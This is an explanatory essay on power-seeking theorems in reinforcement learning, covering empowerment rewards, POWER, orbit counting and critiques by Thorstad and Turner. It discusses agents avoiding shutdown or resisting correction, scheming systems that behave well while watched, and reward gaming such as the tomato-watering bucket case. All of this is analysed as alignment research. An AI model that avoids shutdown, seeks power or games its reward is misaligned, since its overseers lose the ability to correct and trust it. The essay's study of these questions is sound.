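# Does rewarding empowerment close the gap between power-seeking theorems and trained agents?

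## Optimal policies, trained policies and rewards for power

In research on artificial intelligence, power-seeking means behaviour that gains or keeps an agent's ability to influence what happens next: staying switched on, collecting resources, leaving options open. Theorems published from 2021 on show that perfect agents tend to behave this way under most of the goals one could give them. But real agents are imperfect products of training, and nobody picks their goals at random, so critics doubt that the theorems apply to them. One possible reply is to reward the agent for power directly instead of relying on power-seeking to arise as a by-product. The question is whether rewarding control over the future can close the gap between the theorems and real agents.

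The phrase "the agent seeks power" can refer to several claims, and the answer depends on which one is meant. Distinguishing them requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

### States, actions and reward

The standard description of an agent and its surroundings is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or, in some versions, to each combination of state and action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. When there are few states and actions, one can draw the process as a graph with states as nodes and actions as arrows,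 as Kevin Murphy does in his overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start with such a process, without a reward function, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the paper that began the run of theorems and was published at NeurIPS in 2021. They can then hold a world fixed and ask how the best behaviour in it changes as the reward function varies.

An agent collects rewards over time, and the usual way to add them up is the discounted return,

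$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's overview with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps for 0.84. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The discount rate matters a good deal for power, because power mostly pays off later. An agent with $\gamma$ near 0 has little use for a strong position, while for an agent with $\gamma$ near 1 a strong position may be worth a long detour.

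A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the return one should expect from starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$. A policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for a given reward function if

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every state } s.$$

The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an optimal policy as one that is best from every state at once, including states the agent would hardly ever see. An optimal policy need not be sensible. A policy that shuts the machine down at the first opportunity is optimal if the reward is highest when the machine is off.

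If the designers know the transition and reward functions, and the states fit in a table, they can compute an optimal policy. Usually they know neither function well enough, or the table would be too large, so they train a policy instead. Training starts with a policy whose parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, produce more or less random behaviour. As the agent acts, the learning algorithm records each state, action, reward and next state. It uses these records to estimate how much return tends to follow each action, then adjusts the parameters to make the actions with higher estimates more likely. This cycle repeats, sometimes for a billion steps. The agent has to experiment with some actions, because the algorithm has no record of an action the agent never tries. The parameters at the end of training define the trained policy. Reward shaped those parameters, but the trained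 policy only takes in states and puts out actions, so it can run without any reward.

A trained policy can perform superbly and still be far from optimal. Backgammon has roughly 10^20 positions. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to play it at an expert level, yet it may well choose badly in a large share of those positions, because games between strong players never reach them. Training mainly improves a policy in the situations the agent encounters. If an agent rarely or never faced a choice about its own shutdown during training, that choice is among those where we have least reason to expect optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues write that in high-dimensional environments "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal", and that their results cover only optimal policies in finite processes. Although their theorems don't prove it, they reasonably expect the key conclusions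 to generalise, because the whole field works to push trained policies towards optimality.

### Rewards that do not come from a task

In most applications the reward measures success at a job. A chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss; a walking robot gets points for moving forward. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this extrinsic reward and set it against intrinsic reward, which a program computes from the agent's own situation without reference to any task. The idea came over from psychology, where Harry Harlow observed in 1950 that monkeys would work at puzzles with nothing to gain by it. The machine versions include a bonus for reaching states that the agent has seldom visited, and a bonus for transitions that it predicted badly. Designers often mix the two kinds of reward,

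$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{int}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{ext}},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 setting how much the intrinsic part counts. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no task left.

Yu and colleagues' list of intrinsic rewards includes empowerment, the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choices can carry into its future states. The research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, but not on the agent's current policy. Rewarding empowerment therefore rewards an agent for being in a state where it could have a lot of influence, whether or not it uses any of that influence.

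An intrinsic reward is a number that the designers' code computes, and the learning algorithm uses it exactly as it would use an extrinsic reward such as a chess score. The word "intrinsic" can misleadingly suggest that the agent has a drive, like hunger. Whether training with either kind of reward gives the agent anything that should be called a drive is a separate question.

Until recently, agents were trained on empowerment mostly in toy environments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained them with no task reward in environments including Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. The reward was an estimate of how empowered the agent was in each state it reached. The agents gathered wood and saplings, built crafting tables, made tools, and dodged or killed zombies. A comparison agent, which received a reward of 1 for every step it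 stayed alive, learned to survive but never took up the more complex crafting. The empowerment reward evidently produced more than survival, which would be a rather limited kind of power on its own.

### Power as a means, as a reward and as a learned goal

The older worry about power-seeking, which doesn't involve intrinsic rewards, starts from a distinction between final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their own goals from modification. He called these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarizes the case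 for self-protection with the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if someone has turned it off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of the usual candidates are forms of power. An agent that survives keeps at least some ability to advance its goals, while resources, information and better cognition all add to that ability. He explains that the thesis is attractive because it would allow predictions about an agent whose final goals are completely unknown.

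Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, identifies a hidden step in Bostrom's "therefore" by splitting the thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" says that certain things would help with many goals, and "Goal Pursuit" says that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also argues that Goal Pursuit would not be enough for catastrophe, which would require agents to pursue power to an extreme degree.

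Thorstad's split shows that assuming optimality makes the step from "power would increase the return" to "the agent takes the power" true by definition. An optimal policy uses any means that would raise the return, so a scruple against robbing banks has an effect only if it is already in the reward function. For a trained policy, the step is an empirical claim that training may or may not have made true.

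People mean three different things when they call an agent power-seeking. One is seeking power as a means, as the chess robot does: it is rewarded for chess and holds on to power only because power helps it at chess. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about this kind of power-seeking. The researchers measure how much power a state offers with a quantity they call POWER, which is roughly the best return obtainable from that state, averaged over many reward functions.

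Ji and colleagues trained their agents with power as the reward. This is a fact about the training set-up, and anyone can confirm it by reading the code. It is true from the first step of training and would remain true even if the agent never learned anything.

Power can also be a learned goal, meaning that the trained agent has come to pursue power, whatever the reward was. The best-known demonstration that a learned goal can differ from the reward is an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, which Thorstad retells. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned the goal of collecting keys, which had been a means during training. In surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent might likewise come to pursue resources or options, and so have power as a learned goal without being rewarded for power. Conversely, an agent rewarded for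 empowerment might come to pursue whatever accompanied empowerment in training, such as wood and crafting tables, and keep collecting it where it confers no control. Thorstad thinks that such examples depend on very simple systems, and that training on broad data leaves less room for such mistakes. His point bears on how far a learned goal is likely to stray from the reward, but it doesn't justify treating the two as the same.

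An empowerment reward therefore means that training rewards power by definition. The claims that the agent succeeds in gaining power and that it has come to pursue power each need a separate argument.

### A world with four states

A small example can test those arguments. It has three live states, A, B and C, and one off state. From any live state, the agent can move in one step to any other state or stay where it is. Moves always succeed. Once the agent is in the off state, every action keeps it there.

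Turner and colleagues call a state a 1-cycle if some action keeps the agent there, and a terminal state if every action does. All four states here are 1-cycles, and the off state is also terminal. Murphy's overview, like much of the field, gives terminal states a reward of zero. Here the off state has its own reward, like any other state, and the agent collects it at every step it spends there. If that reward were fixed at zero, a reward function could make shutdown attractive only by penalizing the agent for staying on, which would bias the comparison between shutting down and staying on.

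The example contains no other agents, so no human can switch the agent off, and it enters the off state only by its own action. "Avoiding shutdown" here means never choosing that state, which is much milder than resisting someone who wants to turn the machine off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, saying that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. The example is also too easy to show much of a gap between optimal and trained policies. Only three entries in a policy matter, one for each live state, so a learning algorithm would soon find an optimal policy.

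Even so, the three kinds of power-seeking already look different in it. Suppose that only state A carries a reward. An optimal policy goes to A and stays there, and it avoids the off state because no path leads from there to A. This is close to a minimal case of power as a means. Suppose instead that the reward is empowerment. The same states can be reached from each of the three live states, so all three earn the same reward, and the off state earns less. An optimal policy can move among A, B and C or stay in any of them, as long as it never enters the off state.

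We have to change the world to find out what a trained agent has learned to pursue. If we remove the exits from A and run the trained policy without further training, an agent whose learned goal is to be at A will enter and stay, while an agent whose learned goal is control will avoid A just as it avoids the off state. Before the change, both could have spent all their time at A, so counting shutdowns would not have distinguished them. Knowing the training reward isn't enough either. An agent trained on empowerment may have learned only to avoid the off state, which was enough to earn the full reward in the original world, and such an agent might enter the sealed A as readily as anywhere else.

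## What the 2021 theorems prove about optimal policies

Proving that optimal policies tend to seek power requires definitions of "power" and "tend to". Turner and colleagues define power as an average over many reward functions. To define "tend to", they take a reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour one behaviour over another. How much the theorems imply about any real agent depends largely on this way of counting.

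### POWER as an average over goals

On what philosophers call the dispositional view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number by treating each reward function as a goal. The best return an agent could get from a state then measures how well it could achieve that goal from there. They average over a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions and make two corrections:

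$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return of an optimal policy for the reward function $R$, starting from state $s$ with discount rate $\gamma$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the reward functions in $\mathcal{D}$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. The fraction in front divides by the total weight on future steps, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which turns the discounted sum into an average reward per future step. Without the fraction, the quantity would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

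In the four-state example, suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. From live state A, an optimal policy goes straight to the state with the highest reward and stays there, so

$$V^*_R(A,\gamma) = R(A) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max\{R(A),R(B),R(C),R(\text{off})\}.$$

When we put this into the formula, $R(A)$ and the fractions cancel, which leaves the expected highest of four draws. The probability that all four draws fall below $x$ is $x^4$, so

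$$\text{POWER}(A) = \int_0^1 (1-x^4)\,dx = \tfrac{4}{5}.$$

The same goes for B and C. An agent in the off state only ever collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the off state's POWER is 1/2.

The gap between 4/5 and 1/2 comes entirely from the agent choosing a policy to suit its reward function. If it had to commit to a path before it had a reward function, every path would average 1/2 per step, and being in a live state would be worth no more than being off.

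Neither number depends on $\gamma$, because the agent can reach any state from A in one step. Turner and colleagues prove that a state's POWER can't exceed the expected highest reward across all states. A state reaches this bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one deterministic step and then stay there. The three live states therefore have as much POWER as any state could.

In less convenient worlds the discount rate does matter. One state in the paper lets the agent either stay put or visit a neighbouring state, which it has to leave again at the next step. With uniform rewards, that state's POWER is

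$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

which is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent and falls towards 7/12 for a very patient one. The impatient agent's return depends almost entirely on the next step, where it has a free choice between two states. The patient agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

Patience also limits how quickly POWER can change. Turner and colleagues prove that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of those states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 0.01. So for a patient agent, a single step can change POWER substantially only if the agent can't undo it in one step, as when it enters the off state.

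One action seeks more POWER than another, by their definition, if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. In the example, staying at A seeks more POWER than shutting down, so an agent that stays at A forever is power-seeking in this sense, even though it acquires nothing.

POWER also depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 to the off state and 0 to every other state, the off state has a POWER of 1, the maximum. In the four-state example, so do the live states, since the agent can reach the off state from any of them. At a fork between two separate regions, however, the left branch can have more POWER than the right under one distribution and less under another. Showing that one branch generally offers more power therefore requires a comparison that doesn't depend on a particular distribution.

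### Orbits, and what "most" means

Permuting a reward function means reassigning the same numbers to the states in a different order. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions that permuting it can produce.

The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to A, B, C and the off state in $4! = 24$ ways. An agent in A can reach any state in one step, so its optimal policy at any discount rate is to go to the state with reward 4.

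| State with the highest reward | Permutations | Optimal behaviour from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Stay |
| B | 6 | Move to B and stay |
| C | 6 | Move to C and stay |
| Off | 6 | Shut down |

For any four different reward values, staying on is optimal in 18 of the 24 permutations and shutting down in 6.

Turner and colleagues describe this kind of comparison as a vote among the members of the orbit. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two quantities we want to compare, such as the probability that staying on is optimal and the probability that shutting down is. They write $f_1 \ge_{\text{most}} f_2$ if, for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions,

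$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big| \;\ge\; \big|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|.$$

A distribution also has an orbit, which we get by applying each permutation to every reward function in it. Permuting the uniform distribution above changes nothing, so its orbit has only one member and the inequality must hold for the distribution itself. It does, because staying on is optimal with probability 3/4 and shutting down with probability 1/4. Early versions of the paper covered only distributions like this one, in which the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed. The published theorems use orbits to cover any distribution.

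This requirement is strong because the inequality must hold in every orbit, so designers can't pick a set of reward values for which most arrangements favour shutdown. It is also weak, because ties count for neither side and $f_1$ only needs at least as many votes as $f_2$. An action counts as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it, so several actions can be optimal at once. If every state has the same reward, every action is optimal, the vote is 0 to 0, and the relation still holds.

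Staying on is optimal for at least as many members of the orbit as shutdown is. If the off state has the highest reward in one member, swapping that reward with A's gives another member in which staying on is optimal. Swapping back recovers the original, so each member in which shutdown is optimal is matched with a different member in which staying on is optimal.

This one swap guarantees only that shutdown is optimal in at most half of the permutations. The larger majority in the example comes from also swapping the off state with B or with C, which turns the same 6 permutations into 12 more that favour staying on. With 99 live states and equally free movement, shutdown would be optimal in 1 permutation in 100. Turner and colleagues suspected that complex environments strengthen the tendency in this way, but they left the question open. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking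 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports lower bounds that rise as more power is at stake.

### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 of the paper compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, that the agent could take in the same state $s$. To compare what lies beyond them, Turner and colleagues use visit distributions. A visit distribution records how often the agent visits each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted:

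$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up gives the policy's return. The set of visit distributions that the agent can bring about is therefore a complete description of its options, whatever the reward function turns out to be.

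The proposition requires the options after $a$ to contain a copy of the options after $a'$. This means that, by swapping the labels of some pairs of states, we can turn every visit distribution available after $a'$ into one available after $a$. If so, two conclusions follow at every discount rate, each under a further condition:

- If the agent can never return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much expected POWER as $a'$, in the "most" sense.
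- If the agent can reach the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those two actions in $s$ (or an action with identical effects), then $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$, again in the "most" sense.

If $a$ has an option outside the copy that is strictly the best for some reward function and discount rate, the majority can't also favor the other action.

In the paper's running example, the agent starts at a junction and can enter a left room, a right room, or a terminal state. It can't come back from any of them. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. The agent can stay in either inner state of the right room, but in only one inner state of the left room. If we swap the labels of the two rooms, every path through the left room becomes a possible path through the right room, which also has a few more. Both further conditions hold, so going right tends to be optimal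 and to seek POWER, compared with going left.

Thorstad applies the same proposition to the terminal state in this world, treating shutdown as the smallest room, and concludes that shutting down is optimal less often than entering either room, at every discount rate. But the graph doesn't support treating shutdown as a room. An agent that shuts down is in its final state from the next step, whereas an agent that enters a room first spends a step at the entrance, where it can't stay. No relabelling turns the path to the terminal state into a path through a room. This matters for an impatient agent, because the reward at the entrance may outweigh everything that comes after it.

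The four-state example satisfies only part of the proposition. Moving from A to B seeks more POWER than shutting down, because swapping B and the off state turns the single path available after shutdown into a path available after moving to B, and because the agent can't return to A once it is off. But the condition for the claim about optimality fails, because the agent can reach C directly without going through B. In the table, moving to B is optimal in 6 permutations, the same number as shutting down. Staying on in some way is optimal in 18 permutations, but no single action that keeps the agent on is optimal more often than shutting down. An action can therefore seek more POWER without being optimal more often, and the paper's appendix contains a world in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

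### Avoiding a terminal state

Because the copying condition is so demanding, Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for the limiting case $\gamma = 1$. In this case, a policy is optimal if it maximises the average reward per step in the long run. Anything that happens only a few times, such as a step at an entrance, does not affect that average.

Now only the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the long run matters. The paper's term for a list of these fractions is "recurrent state distribution". If the agent settles in B, the fraction is 1 for B and 0 elsewhere. If it alternates between B and C forever, the fraction is 1/2 for each.

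Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of such long-run outcomes, $D$ and $D'$, that the agent can bring about from the same state. It assumes that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, in the same sense of swapping labels as before. It also assumes that any outcome outside both sets that is strictly the best for some reward function involves none of the states that occur in $D$ or $D'$. Under these conditions, ending up in $D$ is optimal at least as often as ending up in $D'$, in the "most" sense. If $D$ also contains an outcome outside the copy that is strictly the best for some reward function, then the same statement with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged is false.

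Corollary 6.14 is the special case that bears on shutdown. Let $D'$ be the single outcome of staying in some state $x$ forever, and let $D$ be every other outcome. No outcomes are left over, so the condition about leftover outcomes holds automatically. The agent only needs to be able to reach, with certainty, both $x$ and at least one other state in which it can stay. Then most permutations favour ending up somewhere other than $x$, or at least don't favour $x$. If there is a third such state, the same claim with $D$ and $D'$ swapped is false.

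In the four-state example, $x$ can be the off state, and the corollary agrees with the count of 18 to 6. But $x$ can also be A. By the table, settling in A is optimal in 6 permutations and settling elsewhere is optimal in 18, the same counts as for shutdown. So the corollary applies to any single state where the agent could end up, not specifically to shutdown, and it holds because there are several other such states.

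Shutdown differs from A in that the agent can't leave the off state. An agent that ends up in C may pass through A on the way. Similarly, Turner and colleagues note that a robot in a room tends not to idle forever in one particular spot, though it may well cross that spot. But an agent can avoid ending up in a terminal state only by never entering it.

The theorems' best-known illustration is Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The example keeps the game's rules but drops its score, so a reward function may assign any number to any screen. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays for ever in a terminal state that shows the final configuration. In the position discussed, going left means immediate death, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. The corollary implies that policies that maximise average reward tend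 not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like Pac-Man's usual score.

The corollary shows that most permutations of a reward function don't favour dying by going left, but it doesn't show that the player goes on to survive. Every later game-over screen is also a terminal state, so a reward function that is highest for dying in the opposite corner still counts as one that favours not going left.

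It also relies on the agent being able to reach particular outcomes with certainty. If the ghosts moved at random, a player who stayed alive for now could not guarantee any particular final screen, and the corollary would not apply as stated. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the conditions of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet.

The result also doesn't automatically carry over to agents that discount the future slightly. POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. For the claim about which outcomes are optimal, the authors leave the corresponding step to future work. The four-state example doesn't need this step, because the count is the same at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

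### When we know the reward function

Turner and colleagues remark that the theorems apply to individual reward functions, including one we know exactly, and not only to agents whose goals we don't know. This is true, but it is easy to read far too much into it.

A known reward function is equivalent to a distribution with all its weight on that function. The orbit of that distribution consists of the function's permutations, and the theorems are claims about most of those permutations. They don't establish whether the known function is in the majority. Suppose there are three live states and an off state, and the designers give the off state a reward of 1 and each live state 0. An optimal agent will shut down. The orbit has four members, one for each state that could have the 1, and staying on is optimal in the three where a live state has it. The theorem therefore holds even though the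 agent shuts down under the designers' reward function.

Thorstad gives a similar example in the world with two rooms. An agent assigns 3 to the terminal state, 2 to each inner state of the left room, 1 to each inner state of the right room, and 0 to the junction and the entrances. It prefers shutdown. If we swap the terminal state's 3 with one of the right room's 1s, the agent prefers the right room when $\gamma$ is above 1/3, because it earns 0 for one step at the entrance before it reaches the 3. But the swap produces a different agent, and the original one still shuts down.

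For a known reward function, then, the theorems are informative mainly about mistakes in specifying it. If the designers want the agent to accept shutdown, and an error scrambles which states get which rewards, most of the possible scramblings won't make the agent prefer shutdown to staying on. This is a reason to specify rewards carefully, but it doesn't predict what an agent will do if the designers specified its rewards correctly.

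An empowerment reward is also a single known reward function. In the four-state example, where only the off state earns less than the rest, its orbit has four members, one for each state that could have the low reward. Under the actual empowerment reward, the off state has the low reward, and only staying on is optimal. Under the other three members, a live state has it, and the agent does equally well by shutting down or by staying in one of the other live states. The general theorem holds only narrowly here, since one member favors staying on and none favors shutting down. But the empowerment reward itself makes shutdown strictly worse, which we can see from the reward function without counting its permutations.

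### What the theorems assume

Turner and colleagues state most of the limits of their results. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite processes, and they assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, whereas most real tasks are only partially observable. The appendix defines a version of POWER for agents that can't compute optimal policies, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to other ways of making decisions, but the 2021 theorems don't cover either.

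Some of the paper's more alarming sentences go beyond its theorems. In the discussion section, the authors write that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This follows from the corollary if the other conditions hold and the model includes a human who will press the switch unless the agent intervenes, because avoiding the off state then means stopping the human. The authors also conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad objects that more argument is needed to show that keeping options open leads to disempowering people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

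Thorstad also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how we divide the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. We can do the same in the four-state example by replacing the off state with four connected off states, perhaps differing only in what the idle machine's screen displays. If all seven states now have different rewards, an off state has the highest reward in 4/7 of the permutations, so shutting down is optimal in most of them.

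Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems therefore face an awkward choice. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case shutdown avoidance has an easy fix. Or they can reply that any sensible agent would value all those idle states about equally, but that means giving up on counting permutations. I think the reply is right, but it does require that concession. The theorems are true of both versions of the world. But someone has to decide which differences between states a reward function may depend on, and that decision can change what is optimal for most reward functions.

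Finally, the vote gives each permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and they note elsewhere that designers usually try to write a good reward function. Suppose designers want the agent to shut down and get the rewards right nine times out of ten. Otherwise, they pick one of the 24 permutations at random. The agent then avoids shutdown with probability $0.1 \times 18/24 = 0.075$, even though avoiding shutdown is optimal under 18 of the 24 permutations.

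In his dissertation, Turner writes that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. But the theorems only count permutations. Turning that count into a probability requires some account of how likely each permutation is to become an actual agent's goal. That likelihood depends on how people design and train agents.

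## The objection that trained agents are neither optimal nor given random goals

Critics who doubt that the 2021 theorems apply to real agents tend to combine three claims. The first is that training produces suboptimal policies. The second is that designers and training shape an agent's goals, so counting permutations does not give a probability. The third is that a trained agent may not pursue its reward at all. These claims need separate answers, because a proof about suboptimal agents would not show which goals agents have, and even a good account of those goals would leave their competence unproven.

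### Falling short of the optimum

As Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge, trained agents need not be even close to optimal. The disagreement is over how much this matters.

A defender of the theorems can reply that an agent doesn't need the best policy to find one that is better than being switched off. A mediocre chess player often misses the best move but can still avoid checkmate in one. If staying on is better under most reward functions, by a margin that a moderately capable agent would notice, then the conclusion should still hold for agents that fall well short of optimal.

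The four-state example shows what this reply depends on. Suppose an agent in A makes the optimal choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the four states at random. Shutting down is optimal in 6 of the 24 permutations, so the average chance that the agent shuts down is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{4}+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}=\frac14,$$

exactly as for an optimal agent. Now suppose that every mistake takes the agent to the off state. The chance becomes $\frac14+\frac34\varepsilon$, which is more than half once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/3. For a single choice, then, the direction of the errors matters more than how many there are.

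Over many steps, even undirected errors add up, because the off state is permanent. Suppose staying at A is optimal for an agent, but it picks its next state at random 4% of the time. It then has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, and after 69 steps it is more likely to be off than on. An optimal agent with the same reward function would stay on forever. So the 2021 result about where agents end up in the long run does not hold even for an agent that nearly always acts optimally.

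After training, agents often run without such random moves, and they then make the same wrong choice each time they reach the same state. Whether those errors lead towards shutdown or away from it depends on what the agent experienced in training, and the theorems don't model training.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the argument depends on agents clever enough to overpower humanity, yet models them with tools too simple to capture human thinking. He calls this the "wise fool problem." He doubts that we can learn much by counting permutations about an agent that can think through the reasons for and against shutting down.

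This complaint is weaker than it looks, because a reward function in the theorems only ranks outcomes, and the agent's reasoning about how to reach the highest-ranked ones can be as sophisticated as you like. The difficulty arises if the agent cares about something the states leave out, such as whether it had to deceive someone to stay on. Somebody would then have to add that to the description of the states, which can change the count, as with Dreamland.

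### Goals that somebody chose

The wise fool problem is one of five challenges in Thorstad's 2024 paper. Two others concern what the theorems would establish even if they applied. "Premise shifting" is his name for the gap between keeping options open and disempowering humanity, and "threat durability" is the question of whether a simple fix, such as Dreamland, would remove the danger. The remaining two, "designer neutrality" and "amorality", concern where an agent's goals come from.

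The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an agent. Thorstad replies that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and that a result without them shows at most that designers should use some judgement. He says a claim about most permutations of the rewards can be read in two ways. If it is about how a particular agent decides, it is irrelevant, because the agent acts on the reward function it has. If it is about how easily the agent could have turned out differently, it assumes that designers and training environments could easily have scrambled the rewards.

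In his 2026 paper, Thorstad develops this into a charge of "motivational inertness". He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives a man who would rather rob her. But it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have become that man, even with different parents and a different upbringing. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Helping is now the best action in only a quarter of the permutations of these values, down from half, yet he is no more likely to have become a criminal.

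Turner has come to a similar view of counting arguments. The memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) disputes the claim that training will probably produce "schemers", systems that behave well in training while secretly planning to pursue other ends. The claim rests on the observation that many more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Turner borrows a counterexample from ordinary machine learning, a neural network trained on 992 worked problems in adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and practically all the functions that fit the 992 problems give wrong answers for most other pairs. By the logic of counting, the network should have learned one of those functions, but it learned to add.

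In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing his two papers on power-seeking. He says in the memo that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems, and he blames the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek to maximise reward. He does not retract the mathematics. The memo does not cover cases where developers deliberately train a system to be agentic and autonomous, and he still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects.

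The addition example shows that the number of functions with some property can be a very poor guide to what training produces, but it doesn't show which goals training favours. Turner allows that a better count might be informative, such as a measure of how much of a network's parameter space leads to each kind of behaviour, but he says nobody understands that space well enough to make such a count.

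Goals chosen by designers are not necessarily safer than random ones. Designers usually want an agent to do a job, and an agent can do most jobs only while it is on. In the four-state example, an optimal agent always stays on if only A carries a reward, but if four different rewards are assigned to the states at random, it stays on with probability 3/4. Ordinary task rewards may well be worse than random ones for this mild form of shutdown avoidance. Thorstad could accept this and still make the premise-shifting objection, since an agent that stays on to do its job need not disempower anybody. Thorstad points out that the theorems are equally compatible with an agent that wants power in order to save the whales.

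Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an older theorem without counting permutations. They divide the universe into regions and let an agent move resources between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, it will strip that region of resources whenever doing so leaves it better off elsewhere. If it cares only up to some limit $c$, it will still do so when the gain elsewhere exceeds $c$. Whether the agent strips the region where people live then depends on how much weight it gives that region. As Thorstad observes, the designers presumably set that weight, and he thinks they could easily make it large.

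In the model, somebody sets the weight by typing in a number. Designers of a trained network can only choose the rewards and training data and hope that the behaviour follows. Thorstad's 2026 paper discusses cases in which it didn't. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but argues that catastrophe requires a much larger one, in which the agent gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or values something else enough to outweigh it. He doubts that language models would go so badly wrong. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

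That exchange is decent evidence that the model can recognise the right answer, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do over a long task with real tools, where nobody asks it the moral question so plainly.

### What would follow from random goals

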